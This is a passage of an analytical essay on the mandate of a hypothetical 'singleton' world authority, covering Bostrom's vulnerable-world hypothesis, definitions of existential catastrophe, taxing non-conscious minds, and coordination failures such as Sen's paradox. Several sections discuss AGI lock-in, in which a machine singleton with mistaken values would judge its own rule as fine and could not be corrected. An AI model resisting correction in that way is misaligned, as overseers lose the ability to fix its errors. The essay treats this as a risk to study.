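He says that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That requires GDP per head above $14,000. In 2019, when the paper appeared, it was roughly $11,400 at market exchange rates, so the cost would have been about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP per head was roughly $17,500 and the cost would have been 0.8 per cent. By the mid-2020s the market figure had risen to around $14,000, so the claim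 was about right on either measure. Market exchange rates are probably the fairer test because cameras, chips and data storage cost much the same everywhere.

In a country with a GDP per head of $1,000, $140 per person is 14 per cent of national income, far above the world average, so richer countries would have to pay. They couldn't leave any country out, since a single gap might be enough to let an attacker through. If officers earned the average world income, the budget would pay for roughly one per hundred people, with nothing left over for equipment, so software would have to do nearly all of the watching.

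A singleton that blocks catastrophic threats would make mistakes. Bostrom thinks that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Waiting for a dangerous discovery before building the surveillance system may be too late, because the discovery might spread within days while the system would take years to build. A society could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but this would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control of it. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates. Nielsen asks for a stronger standard, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic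 risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He has no design for it, but he is optimistic because most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, so there are obvious improvements that nobody has tried.

Better defences might also reduce the need for policing. Nielsen points out that how destructive a technology is depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage, but he thinks adequate protection against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may be impossible.

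### Restraining states and crowds

Policing does little to prevent a first strike, because the states that would do the policing are also the ones that might attack. It could even make things worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

A body that could hold every state to an agreement would help. It could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to break the agreement. Bostrom says the solution becomes "trivial" with effective global governance, but making that governance effective is the hard part. The superpowers had strong reasons to get rid of most of their nuclear weapons during the Cold War, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

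Changing people's preferences is more promising here than against lone attackers, since there may be only a handful of states to persuade. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

With worse global warming, there are billions of people to persuade, and Bostrom uses a thought experiment to estimate how little it would take to tempt them. In it, an action saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take it if X were zero. Bostrom guesses that the X needed to tempt half of humanity is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent, which is less than $140 for someone who earns $14,000 a year.

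A purely selfish person can have good reason not to help prevent devastation. By the GDP threshold, devastation costs the average person at least half their income for ten years, or at least five years' income in total. Leaving aside the risk of death, a selfish person would give up 1 per cent of a year's income to prevent it only if their own choice had more than a 1 in 500 chance of deciding the outcome. When 4 billion other people must also contribute, the chance is usually far smaller.

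If altruism doubled, so that it took a gain of 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent to tempt half the population, this would prevent disaster only where the gain lay between those two figures. The estimate is uncertain. Bostrom supports it by noting how little most people give to global charity, but he concedes that people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good.

A global authority could solve the problem of harmful emissions by taxing or banning them, and would seldom need to watch anyone closely. Emissions take time to accumulate, so states can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Surveillance would matter more if the harmful behaviour were hard to observe or could spread quickly, as with a criminal gang that grows by killing everyone who refuses to join. Governments have sometimes managed without any new authority, as when they successfully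 dealt with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol.

Blocking some threats requires both policing and global governance. Suppose that one release of an engineered germ could kill billions, and one state refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. That state endangers everyone, however well governed it is otherwise. Policing could stop attackers from releasing the germ, but only global governance could make that state do the policing.

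The risk researcher David Manheim thinks the list of vulnerabilities is incomplete. In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), he argues that harmless inventions can pile up until civilisation collapses. Efficient farming once needed a mine, a blacksmith and draft animals. It now depends on satellites, chip factories, futures markets and remote servers, which have dependencies of their own. Companies underinvest in robustness because the most a company can lose is its own existence, however much its failure harms everyone else. When small failures are rare, nobody looks for the weaknesses that could cause a large one.

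Manheim thinks that global governance and restrictions on technology would help, but that preventive policing would not, because there is no plot to discover. His argument depends on several things being true at once, including that people notice the fragility only when it is too late to go back to simpler systems. If he is right, blocking threats would include a kind of maintenance, where there is nobody to stop and no single dangerous act to forbid.

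### Catching mistakes

Neither policing nor agreement between states is enough against a Type 0 vulnerability, because the risk is hidden and the people in charge would all want to go ahead. They would need a better assessment of the risk. But Bostrom points out that assessment reduces risk only if someone acts on it, and that one careful laboratory achieves little if careless ones go ahead anyway. Once the danger is known, the problem resembles easy nukes if anyone could run the experiment, or a first strike if governments are racing to run it. The assessors therefore need some way to hold others back, which means policing, global governance or both.

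A singleton could spend ten years studying an experiment without worrying that a rival would run it first. However, if it reached the wrong conclusion, there might be nobody left with the power to object.

Ćirković would like to act earlier, at the point of invention. He argues that all three features of the semi-anarchic condition matter only after a dangerous technology exists, and that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. He suggests that researchers instead map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions depend on which others, and mark the dangerous branches. The map wouldn't have to be complete, he says, just as a good car mechanic doesn't need a full description of every part to know what is likely to fail. In reply to the objection that the task is too complex, he says that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible,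 though he admits that this doesn't show it can be done.

Even a partial map would help people apply a principle Bostrom endorses, that of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But the Castle Bravo scientists had a good map of their subject and were still wrong about one detail they thought they understood. A map of black balls would also help anyone looking for one. Nielsen recounts that the bomb designer Ted Taylor said in an interview that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb. Taylor withheld the details, but a physicist who read the interview worked out a design. Somebody would also still have to stop people from exploring the areas marked as dangerous.

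### One function or several?

| Vulnerability | Example | Preventive policing | Global governance | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: destruction becomes too easy | Easy nukes | Essential | Needed if any state won't police its people | Protective technology; limits on access while the technology is still hard to use |
| Type 2a: a few powerful actors have incentives to destroy | Safe first strike | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential | Friendlier relations between the states involved |
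| Type 2b: many small harms add up | Worse global warming | Seldom needed, unless the harm is hard to observe | Essential | More altruism, which helps only slightly |
| Type 0: hidden risk | Surprising strangelets | Not enough alone, but can hold others back | Not enough alone, but can hold others back | Better risk assessment |
| Fragility, proposed by Manheim | Collapse of interdependent systems | No help | Helpful | Restrictions on technology; more robust systems |

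Threat blocking is one function in the sense that it succeeds only if no devastating event occurs. But it includes jobs that can succeed or fail separately. If every state policed its own people perfectly, two states could still destroy each other. If all states kept all their treaties, someone with an easily made nuclear weapon could still blow up a city, and hundreds of such people could end civilisation. Even if states did both jobs well, an approved experiment could still destroy the planet.

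It makes sense for a mandate to list these jobs separately, because policing affects the private life of everyone on Earth, while an arms treaty mainly affects governments and armies. A person might authorise a body to inspect missile silos but refuse to let it put cameras in homes. "Threat blocking" is therefore best treated as a label for at least three jobs: stopping individuals and small groups, holding states and crowds to agreements, and checking technologies for hidden dangers.

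Holding states and crowds to agreements also overlaps with coordination, another of the four candidate functions. Runaway warming and a first strike that both sides would rather avoid are coordination failures that differ from others mainly in how much is at stake. If a singleton already had a full mandate for coordination, threat blocking would mostly add protection against lone attackers, hidden risks and natural threats such as asteroids, which Bostrom leaves out of his four types.

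### How far the two capacities need to reach

Bostrom defines both capacities narrowly. Preventive policing only has to suppress activities that a very large supermajority of the population, and of domestic stakeholders weighted by their power, strongly disapproves of. Global governance only has to solve coordination problems that would devastate civilisation if left unsolved, such as great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and the worst tragedies of the commons.

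The limit on governance fits the function well, but the limit on policing is too loose. Almost everyone strongly disapproves of murder and burglary, so the police could use the system against all ordinary serious crime. Bostrom counts this as an advantage, because the savings from reduced crime might cover the system's cost. But policing ordinary crime goes far beyond blocking catastrophes, and Neyman's night watchman would leave ordinary murders to states. The limit also fails to protect very small and very unpopular groups. A religious sect with half a per cent of the population could easily have 99 per cent against it. A minimal mandate would have to restrict policing by how much harm an act could do, as well as by how many people oppose it.

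Blocking catastrophic threats requires someone to judge the harm. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, a condition that could make harm possible later. When officials treat risks as security threats, they can justify emergency measures almost anywhere. Hobson and Corry fear that a powerful group would pursue its own interests in the name of humanity, and they call Bostrom's paper an uncritical embrace of security thinking. That is somewhat unfair, since he declines to say whether the two capacities would be good overall and warns that they could protect despots from rebellion. But he also writes that a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would satisfy his hypothesis. He limits which problems the capacities are for but doesn't specify who would hold them.

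Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson objects that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new dangers. He also cites the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law, and doubts that people can reliably weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more governance against those that would justify less. The comparison is especially hard for a singleton, because a permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe.

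## How does the definition of existential catastrophe change the threat-blocking function?

Suppose a dictator takes over the world without killing anyone and looks likely to rule it forever. Whether a threat-blocking singleton should step in depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Some writers count only extinction, while others include the loss of humanity's potential or of the future's expected value. Under the broader definitions, a singleton would have to block far more kinds of threats.

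### Extinction, lost potential and lost expected value

Even extinction needs a careful definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't matter if our descendants left Earth or evolved into a new species, provided they were still intelligent and capable of well-being. Greaves settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how to prevent extinction often depends on what one takes humanity to be. So a singleton with a mandate to protect only *Homo sapiens* might have to stop people from gradually turning themselves into something better.

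An extinction-only definition can also misidentify the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime whose surveillance makes rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime did most of the damage long before. A singleton with an extinction-only mandate would have to leave the regime alone and then protect it from the eruption, which would prolong the tyranny.

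Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, uses a broader definition. An existential risk is one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divides the possible disasters into four classes, which he named bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he gave roughly the same classes plainer names:

- Human extinction (a bang), for example through an engineered virus.
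- Permanent stagnation (a crunch). People survive but never reach a "posthuman" level, with much greater abilities and much longer lives.
- Flawed realisation (a shriek). Civilisation reaches that level, but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- Subsequent ruination (a whimper). Civilisation reaches that level and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

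Under this definition, a singleton would have to do research as well as stop dangerous acts, because Bostrom counts it as a crunch if the necessary technology proves too difficult. The word "desirable" widens the function further. Bostrom notes that if a desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth arrival at the posthuman level in 80 years' time would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He doesn't try to settle whether that view is right. A singleton built on it would have to work urgently on ageing, much like Goertzel's AI Nanny.

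Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that he doesn't mean to exclude the value of other animals. Greaves considers Ord's definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's, since extinction also destroys potential.

Definitions based on potential have trouble with a tyranny that people have a slight chance of escaping. Such a tyranny is clearly something to avoid, but if people did escape, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the probability-weighted average value of possible futures. Suppose that the chance of a flourishing future is 50 per cent before a tyrant takes over and 1 per cent afterwards, and that a future under the tyranny is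 worth nothing. The takeover destroys 98 per cent of the expected value. If the last chance of escape later disappears, the remaining expected value is lost too, which is a second existential catastrophe.

Greaves argues that "potential" has to mean expected value for the definition of existential catastrophe to work. If it meant the best future still possible, a tyranny with a 1 per cent chance of escape would not reduce potential. If it meant how well things would go under humanity's best possible course of action, the definition would exclude many tyrannies by assumption, because they are dangerous precisely when people can't be expected to follow that course.

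Greaves measures a loss against what humanity would lose by dying out immediately and painlessly. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C happened) > α × [E(V) − E(V if humanity died out now)],

where E(V) is the expected value of the future and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that α could be 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The vagueness does little harm in a philosophy paper, but in a mandate it could decide whether a singleton overthrows a government. If a regime would destroy 70 per cent of the future's expected value, the singleton would have to stop it with α at 50 per cent and leave it alone with α at 90 per cent.

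Greaves accepts that whether an event is a catastrophe can depend on who is evaluating it, because the probabilities have to be based on somebody's evidence. For a singleton, the evaluator would presumably be the singleton itself, so the scope of its mandate would depend on its own forecasts.

It also matters whether the definition is based on what an event would cause or on what it would be evidence of. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, although the discovery itself would make nothing worse. Greaves prefers a definition based only on what an event would cause, under which the discovery isn't a catastrophe. She thinks the evidence-based definition is fairly harmless, because people probably can't make the bad news less likely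 without also making good news less likely. But under that definition, a singleton that had to prevent catastrophes but didn't have to bring about good news might find censorship the easiest way to prevent the discovery.

Defining existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value also blurs the line between preventing disasters and achieving good things. Suppose that settling space would make the future a hundred times as valuable, and that the chance of doing so is 50 per cent. Success would nearly double the expected value, while failure would destroy 98 per cent of it and so count as an existential catastrophe. Making success more likely would therefore reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe and raise the chance of what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value. A singleton whose only job was to prevent existential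 catastrophes would then have to promote space settlement.

One way to avoid this result is to require a catastrophe to be an event. Greaves notes that never settling space is more naturally a non-event, though something that made settlement much less likely could still qualify. Bostrom's definition still has this result because it compares humanity with the most optimistic future humanity could reach. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter defended the result, arguing that losing even a small chance of colonising the galaxy would be a catastrophe if that chance accounted for much of the expected value. Another objected that the definition depends entirely on the word "value", which is opaque.

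Cremer and Kemp make a political version of that objection in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They argue that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the field to the values of one group, whose outlook most people don't share. They would separate the study of these risks from ethical questions about whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good. Researchers can do this because they can study how a plague would spread without deciding how valuable the future is. But whoever writes a singleton's mandate has to decide what it should prevent.

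Greaves describes a partial remedy, which is to replace evaluative words with descriptions of the events that seem most important. For example, a mandate could name "a dictatorship over the whole world that its subjects can't remove". The list would still reflect its writers' values, but other people could read it and object before anyone built the singleton.

### Five events

The table shows when each definition would oblige a singleton to act, assuming that its mandate is to prevent existential catastrophes and nothing else.

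| Event | Extinction only | Lost potential | Lost expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the future would have been good |
| A permanent halt to technology | No | Yes, even if nobody causes it | Yes, if some event causes it and progress would have been much better |
| A stable world tyranny | No | Yes if escape is impossible, otherwise unclear | Yes, even with a slight chance of escape |
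| The slow displacement of conscious beings by more competitive ones | Only if no conscious beings survive | Yes | Yes, when some event makes it likely |
| A poor division of space resources | No | Only if the loss is drastic and permanent | Only if it wastes a large enough fraction |

The last row depends heavily on how much value is lost, where α is set, and what makes a future valuable. If a race to colonise space wasted 60 per cent of the future's value, it would be an existential catastrophe with α at 50 per cent but not at 90 per cent. An orderly division that gave almost everything to a few countries might waste nothing, so it would count as one only if fairness were a large part of what makes a future valuable.

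### Taxing minds

The slow displacement of conscious beings best shows how far a broad definition of existential catastrophe can extend the threat-blocking function. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines that people learn to "upload" themselves by running copies of their brains on computers. Uploads could then hire specialised modules for arithmetic, language or even decisions about their own lives, and those who insisted on doing everything themselves would lose ground. The economy might end up consisting of efficient modules, none of them conscious, with nobody to enjoy the wealth. In another version the workers stay conscious, but drudgery pays so well that love, art, games and friendship disappear.

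Humans are mostly free of this pressure today because they reproduce slowly and few want as many children as possible. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could outgrow the economy until incomes fell to subsistence level. Anyone who spent resources on hobbies would then be at a disadvantage.

Some hobbies might survive as costly signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to survive with it, and art or humour might likewise show a mind's abilities. Bostrom doesn't think we can rely on this, because an auditor could probably verify those abilities with fewer resources than a display would take. Some displays are also pure waste, such as the destruction of great wealth in contests between Kwakiutl chiefs.

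Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic". He says others could outcompete them in two ways: they might die out, or they might merely hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose that eudaemonic minds and pure workers start out equally rich, and that their wealth grows by 2 per cent and 3 per cent a year respectively. After 500 years the eudaemonic minds are about 20,000 times richer than they were, but they own less than 1 per cent of everything. A singleton that enforced property rights would have fulfilled an extinction-only mandate, but it would probably have failed a broad one, because nearly all resources would belong to beings whose lives had little or no value.

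Bostrom argues against relying mainly on preventing rivals to uncompetitive minds from ever arising. Copying errors would be easy to eliminate, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine, and preventing all such changes might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also already be willing to give up leisure gladly and make many copies of themselves.

He therefore proposes that a government tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that modules do the work where they bring the greatest returns and conscious life still prospers. He gives three reasons why a free market wouldn't achieve this. The more productive minds might steal from the others, or influence governments to favour them. Eudaemonic minds might gradually lose their own tastes. And the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, which everyone might want but nobody has much reason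 to pay for.

In Bostrom's view, only a singleton could sustain this policy. A single state that foresaw falling behind its rivals might abandon the policy even before any of them overtook it.

Bostrom says the aim is to maximise the resources that eudaemonic minds hold, or at least to keep the amount above zero. Maximising it has no stopping point, whereas keeping it above zero might take only a protected reserve.

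Even without maximising, the singleton would have to decide which minds were conscious and how good their lives were, set tax rates accordingly, and revise them as minds changed. The subsidy would itself select for minds that met the official criteria using the fewest resources, whether or not they enjoyed anything, so the singleton would have to keep updating the criteria. Bostrom also suggests that it could restrict the property rights of non-eudaemonic entities. To enforce its laws across space, it could send out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey them and to pass that desire on to their offspring. Under a broad definition of existential catastrophe, all this permanent economic and social policy would be part of blocking threats.

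A broad definition of existential catastrophe could also widen the use of emergency powers. Bostrom argues that preventing the destruction of humankind can override national sovereignty and may justify a pre-emptive strike, for example against a country that insists on developing self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere. If the definition also covered having the wrong tax code, the same reasoning could justify attacking a country that refused to subsidise hobbies.

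The argument doesn't establish that anyone needs such a policy. Bostrom sees no strong reason to think either that evolution will go wrong by default or that it won't. He also allows that eudaemonic minds could survive a struggle for resources by joining the winning side, if new technology let allies commit themselves permanently. He considers this a wasteful and risky detour, and the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton anyway.

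### When the singleton is the catastrophe

A singleton can itself be an existential catastrophe under the broad definitions. Bostrom classifies a misguided world government that stops technological progress as a crunch, and a repressive world regime as a shriek. He thinks a small group could create such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which limits technology, looks like permanent stagnation by design, but it could be a complete success under an extinction-only definition.

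The danger grows if the singleton is a machine that can keep its goals fixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and that institutions built on it could pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. If Bostrom's singleton wrongly concluded that uploads weren't conscious, it might tax them out of existence even though it was meant to protect them, and nobody could correct it.

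A broad mandate probably wouldn't make a singleton with mistaken values step aside, even though its own rule would be the threat. The singleton would evaluate its rule using those same values, so it would probably be satisfied and fail to notice the flaw.

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* addresses the problem more directly by instructing the night watchman to prevent lock-in. He guesses that the night watchman needn't be a lock-in itself, because its role is so limited. But he admits that a careless specification could cause one. Naming today's major powers in the rules, for example, would be like keeping an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power.

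It is hard to say how far an instruction against lock-in extends. To protect eudaemonic minds, Bostrom's singleton would need a constitution that no internal development could topple, which is a lock-in in the ordinary sense. Yet if nobody taxed the pure workers, competition might lock in a world without eudaemonic minds. The singleton would have to decide which permanent outcome was worse, with no guidance from the instruction. One of Neyman's commenters noted that gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems, could still happen under the night watchman, though enforced peace might help by easing the pressure on states to compete.

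### Narrowing the mandate

An extinction-only mandate is the easiest to write and check, but it would allow permanent tyranny or poverty so long as some conscious beings survived. It could also involve the singleton in social policy. Humanity could die out peacefully if birth rates stayed low enough for long enough, and the singleton would have to interfere with people's decisions about having children unless its mandate made an exception.

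Designers could instead limit the singleton to preventing outcomes that nearly everyone would call catastrophic. People would have to agree only on what to prevent, so this would avoid settling the whole future by popular vote, which *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* dismisses as unrealistic. Tyranny might pass this test more easily than extinction. Greaves notes that some ethical views, such as those that give strong priority to reducing suffering, don't clearly make extinction bad, but that people who hold them would probably still call a permanent totalitarian takeover a catastrophe.

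Agreement would be a poor safeguard against a permanent halt to technology, which a popular religious or ecological movement might welcome. It would be even worse against slow displacement by new minds. They would presumably want to vote, and those that copied themselves fastest would soon have most of the votes.

A reversibility rule would have the singleton prevent only what people couldn't later undo. Countries could then make ordinary mistakes and learn from them, but the rule would permit terrible temporary harm. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all their lives and then dies, after which the world returns to normal. The rule could also allow a war that killed 15 per cent of humanity, which Bostrom would call civilisational devastation, if the survivors rebuilt.

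Bostrom warns that a colonisation race, or an evolutionary process like the one he describes, may be impossible to stop once it has begun. A singleton that waited for proof could therefore act too late, but if it acted on suspicion it would soon be regulating the economy again. Nothing is strictly irreversible, either. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity after its extinction, so "irreversible" has to mean "very unlikely to be undone", and somebody has to choose how unlikely.

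Even so, reversibility seems the most useful of these limits because it can also apply to the singleton's own actions. Designers could forbid any intervention that people would be unable to cancel later. This rule would allow a tax on unconscious labour that a legislature could repeal, but not building permanent obedience into every space colonist. However, a later generation might repeal the tax when it was most needed, and conscious life could then disappear with nearly everyone's consent.

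## Does solving global coordination failures have a limit?

The singleton would solve coordination failures only where everyone involved stood to gain. That condition excludes very little, so it may not make coordination easier to contain than threat blocking.

### Two countries and their armies

Suppose two neighbouring countries must each decide whether to build up its army. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for country A, and the second is how good it is for country B.

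| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A is better off arming, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. B has the same incentives, so both arm and get 2 each. This is a coordination failure, because they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Promises won't fix it, because each country gains by breaking its promise. But if a singleton reliably fined any country that armed, and the fine cost that country more than 1, both would hold back and neither would pay the fine.

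Some coordination failures can be solved with less than this. If arming against a peaceful neighbour were worth only 2, neither country would want to do it, but each might still arm out of fear of the other. Trustworthy inspections might be enough to prevent that.

### Why almost any activity qualifies

An externality is an effect of an activity on people who had no part in the decision. Pollution is the standard example, but others are much less obvious. Suppose an office promotes whoever works the longest hours. If everyone adds an hour a day, the same people get promoted and everyone is more tired, so the whole office might welcome a legal cap on working hours. The same argument applies to cramming for exams, advertising and expensive weddings.

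Allowing compensation widens the class of coordination failures further. If the winners from a change would gain more than the losers would lose, the winners could compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. Any waste then becomes a coordination failure, since everyone would prefer some enforced bargain to it. A singleton with a duty to solve every such failure would have a say in almost everything people do.

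Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) suggests a limit. In one of his examples, sparks from a railway's engines burn a farmer's crops. A Dallas Fed article puts figures on the case. The railway earns $100 a day from one train and $150 from two. The farmer earns $150 from planting one field and $160 from planting two. Each train destroys $60 worth of crops in each planted field. After crop losses, their highest combined earnings are $190, from one train and one field.

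If the law doesn't make the railway pay for fires, it will run two trains, and the farmer will do best by planting one field and earning $30. But the farmer could offer the railway $51 to cancel the second train. The railway would then make $151 and the farmer $39, so both would gain. If the law does make the railway pay, the farmer will plant both fields, knowing that the railway would cover any damage, and the railway will run no trains, because running even one would lose it $20. The railway could then offer the farmer $11 to leave the second field empty. It would run one train and make $29, and the farmer would make $161.

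Both laws lead to one train and one field. When bargaining costs nothing, the parties find the best arrangement themselves, and a singleton has nothing to do except perhaps enforce the deal. Coase knew that bargaining usually costs something, especially among thousands of people. But governments are costly too, so he thought leaving a harmful effect alone was sometimes the best policy.

James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine argued in 1962 that the existence of an externality is not by itself a reason to intervene. They call an externality "Pareto-relevant" if changing the activity that causes it could make someone better off and nobody worse off. The economics blog Knowledge Problem illustrates this with a gardener whose flowers delight the neighbours. Suppose a neighbour would pay $20 for more flowers. If the gardener would plant them for $15, the externality is Pareto-relevant, because any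 payment between $15 and $20 leaves both better off. If the gardener wants $50, the neighbour would still like more flowers, but no bargain would benefit both.

These are good reasons to leave many effects alone, but they don't put any subject off limits. Coase's limit also depends on how many resources it takes to negotiate and govern. A superintelligent singleton might need very few to learn what people want, draft agreements and catch cheats. Many more bargains would then become worth making, so its job would grow with its abilities. One reader of the blog thought it unrealistic to expect politicians with a mandate to "internalize all externalities" to use it without error, bias or a hidden agenda. Better technology might reduce the errors, but it wouldn't obviously reduce bias or hidden agendas.

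Bostrom's list of problems that a singleton would solve shows how broad the coordination function can be. It starts with arms races, which he notes are costly even when they don't end in war. It also includes the race to colonise space, evolution that leads to a radically dystopian future, and extreme inequality, in which a state, an elite group or even one person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of resources.

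Extreme inequality is hard to fit under the definition, because the winner benefits from it. It counts as a coordination failure only if people judge it before they know who will win. If ten countries have equal chances in a race for a technology that will give one of them everything, all ten might prefer a guaranteed tenth. Bostrom seems to have something like this in mind when he says that a singleton created beforehand could have led to a fairer distribution. But the same argument applies far beyond technology races. Before people are born, none of them knows whether they will be rich or healthy, so nearly all inequality would count as a failure to insure one another in time, and a singleton would have to redistribute income across the whole world.

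### Sen's paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved that a singleton can't always make every improvement that everyone wants and still leave private matters to the people concerned.

Majority voting is often criticised as illiberal because a majority could dictate the colour of someone's bedroom walls. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that acting only on unanimous preferences doesn't solve the problem. In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually known as Prude and Lewd. Either could read the book, or neither.

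- Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. Failing that, he would like to read it himself. He thinks leaving it unread is the worst outcome.

Sen then applies two rules. The first is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is socially better. The second is that each person should have the final say over at least one private matter, which here is whether to read a book when the alternative is that nobody reads it.

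1. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that is his decision. So nobody reading is better than Prude reading.
2. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, and that is his decision. So Lewd reading is better than nobody reading.
3. Both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd. So Prude reading is better than Lewd reading.

The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever outcome society chooses, its own rules say that another available outcome is better.

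The conflict does not depend on the details of the book. Suppose one person has the final say between outcomes *x* and *y*, and another has it between *z* and *w*. The first person ranks the four in the order *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The first person decides that *x* ranks above *y*. Both people prefer *y* to *z*. The second person decides that *z* ranks above *w*, and both prefer *w* to *x*, which completes the circle. If the two private matters share an outcome, as they do with the book, the circle is shorter. If both people have the final say over the same pair, their decisions conflict whenever they disagree. So no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can make all unanimous improvements and also leave two people one private decision each.

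Countries could easily be in the same position. Suppose a devout government would rather teach a heretical theory in its own schools, where priests could rebut it, than let its secular neighbour teach it unopposed. The secular government thinks the devout children need the theory more than its own do. Both would prefer a deal under which only the devout country taught it. A singleton that made every improvement both governments wanted would therefore set the curriculum in both countries.

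The book example has the same structure as the arms race. If Prude and Lewd each do as they like, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, and both would prefer the reverse. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, credits this observation to the economist Ben Fine. A singleton that looked only at how people ranked the outcomes could not tell an arms race from two people meddling in each other's reading.

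### Trading rights away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people may trade their rights. Suzumura quotes him describing a tradition in which "a person's rights are his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, by Karni, explains that in Gibbard's system each person has a decisive right over certain outcomes but can give it up. Prude has the right to put the book down, but if he does, Lewd will pick it up. Prude likes that even less than reading the book himself, so he waives his right. Lewd has no reason to waive his, but it only protects him against the book going unread. Prude therefore reads the book, which both prefer to Lewd reading it.

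Gibbard's solution is rather delicate. Suppose one man wants to wear the same colour of shirt as his neighbour, and the neighbour wants to wear a different one. If each has an absolute right to choose his own shirt, one of them will always want to change, even if nobody appeals to unanimity. Gibbard avoids this by having people waive a right whenever the others' response could leave them no better off than before. Jerry Kelly objected that a person should have to waive a right only if using it could leave him worse off, which sounds more reasonable. But Suzumura proved that under Kelly's version the shirt problem returns and no rule works for all preferences.

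Enforcement is another issue. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, agrees with Gibbard in substance and sees nothing illiberal in two people freely making an eccentric deal. A commenter replied that if Lewd broke the deal by picking up the book a week later, the state would have to fine him, and imprison him if he refused to pay. Another thought this absurd, since friends don't file such agreements with the state and no decent liberal state would enforce one. Holbo said that a state can rule out some contracts, such as selling oneself into slavery. That is probably right, but a singleton built to solve coordination failures exists to enforce agreements that people can't enforce among themselves, so someone would have to tell it which ones to refuse.

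In 1976, Sen answered the paradox by restricting the rule about unanimous preferences. A person can prefer something without wanting society to act on that preference. Sen's liberal wants his preferences to count only where they are compatible with other people's choices about their own private matters. If Lewd is a liberal in this sense, he would still enjoy the thought of Prude reading the book, but he wouldn't ask for it. Step 3 then fails, so Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. One such liberal in the society is enough to escape the paradox, provided the rights don't clash with each other as they do with the shirts.

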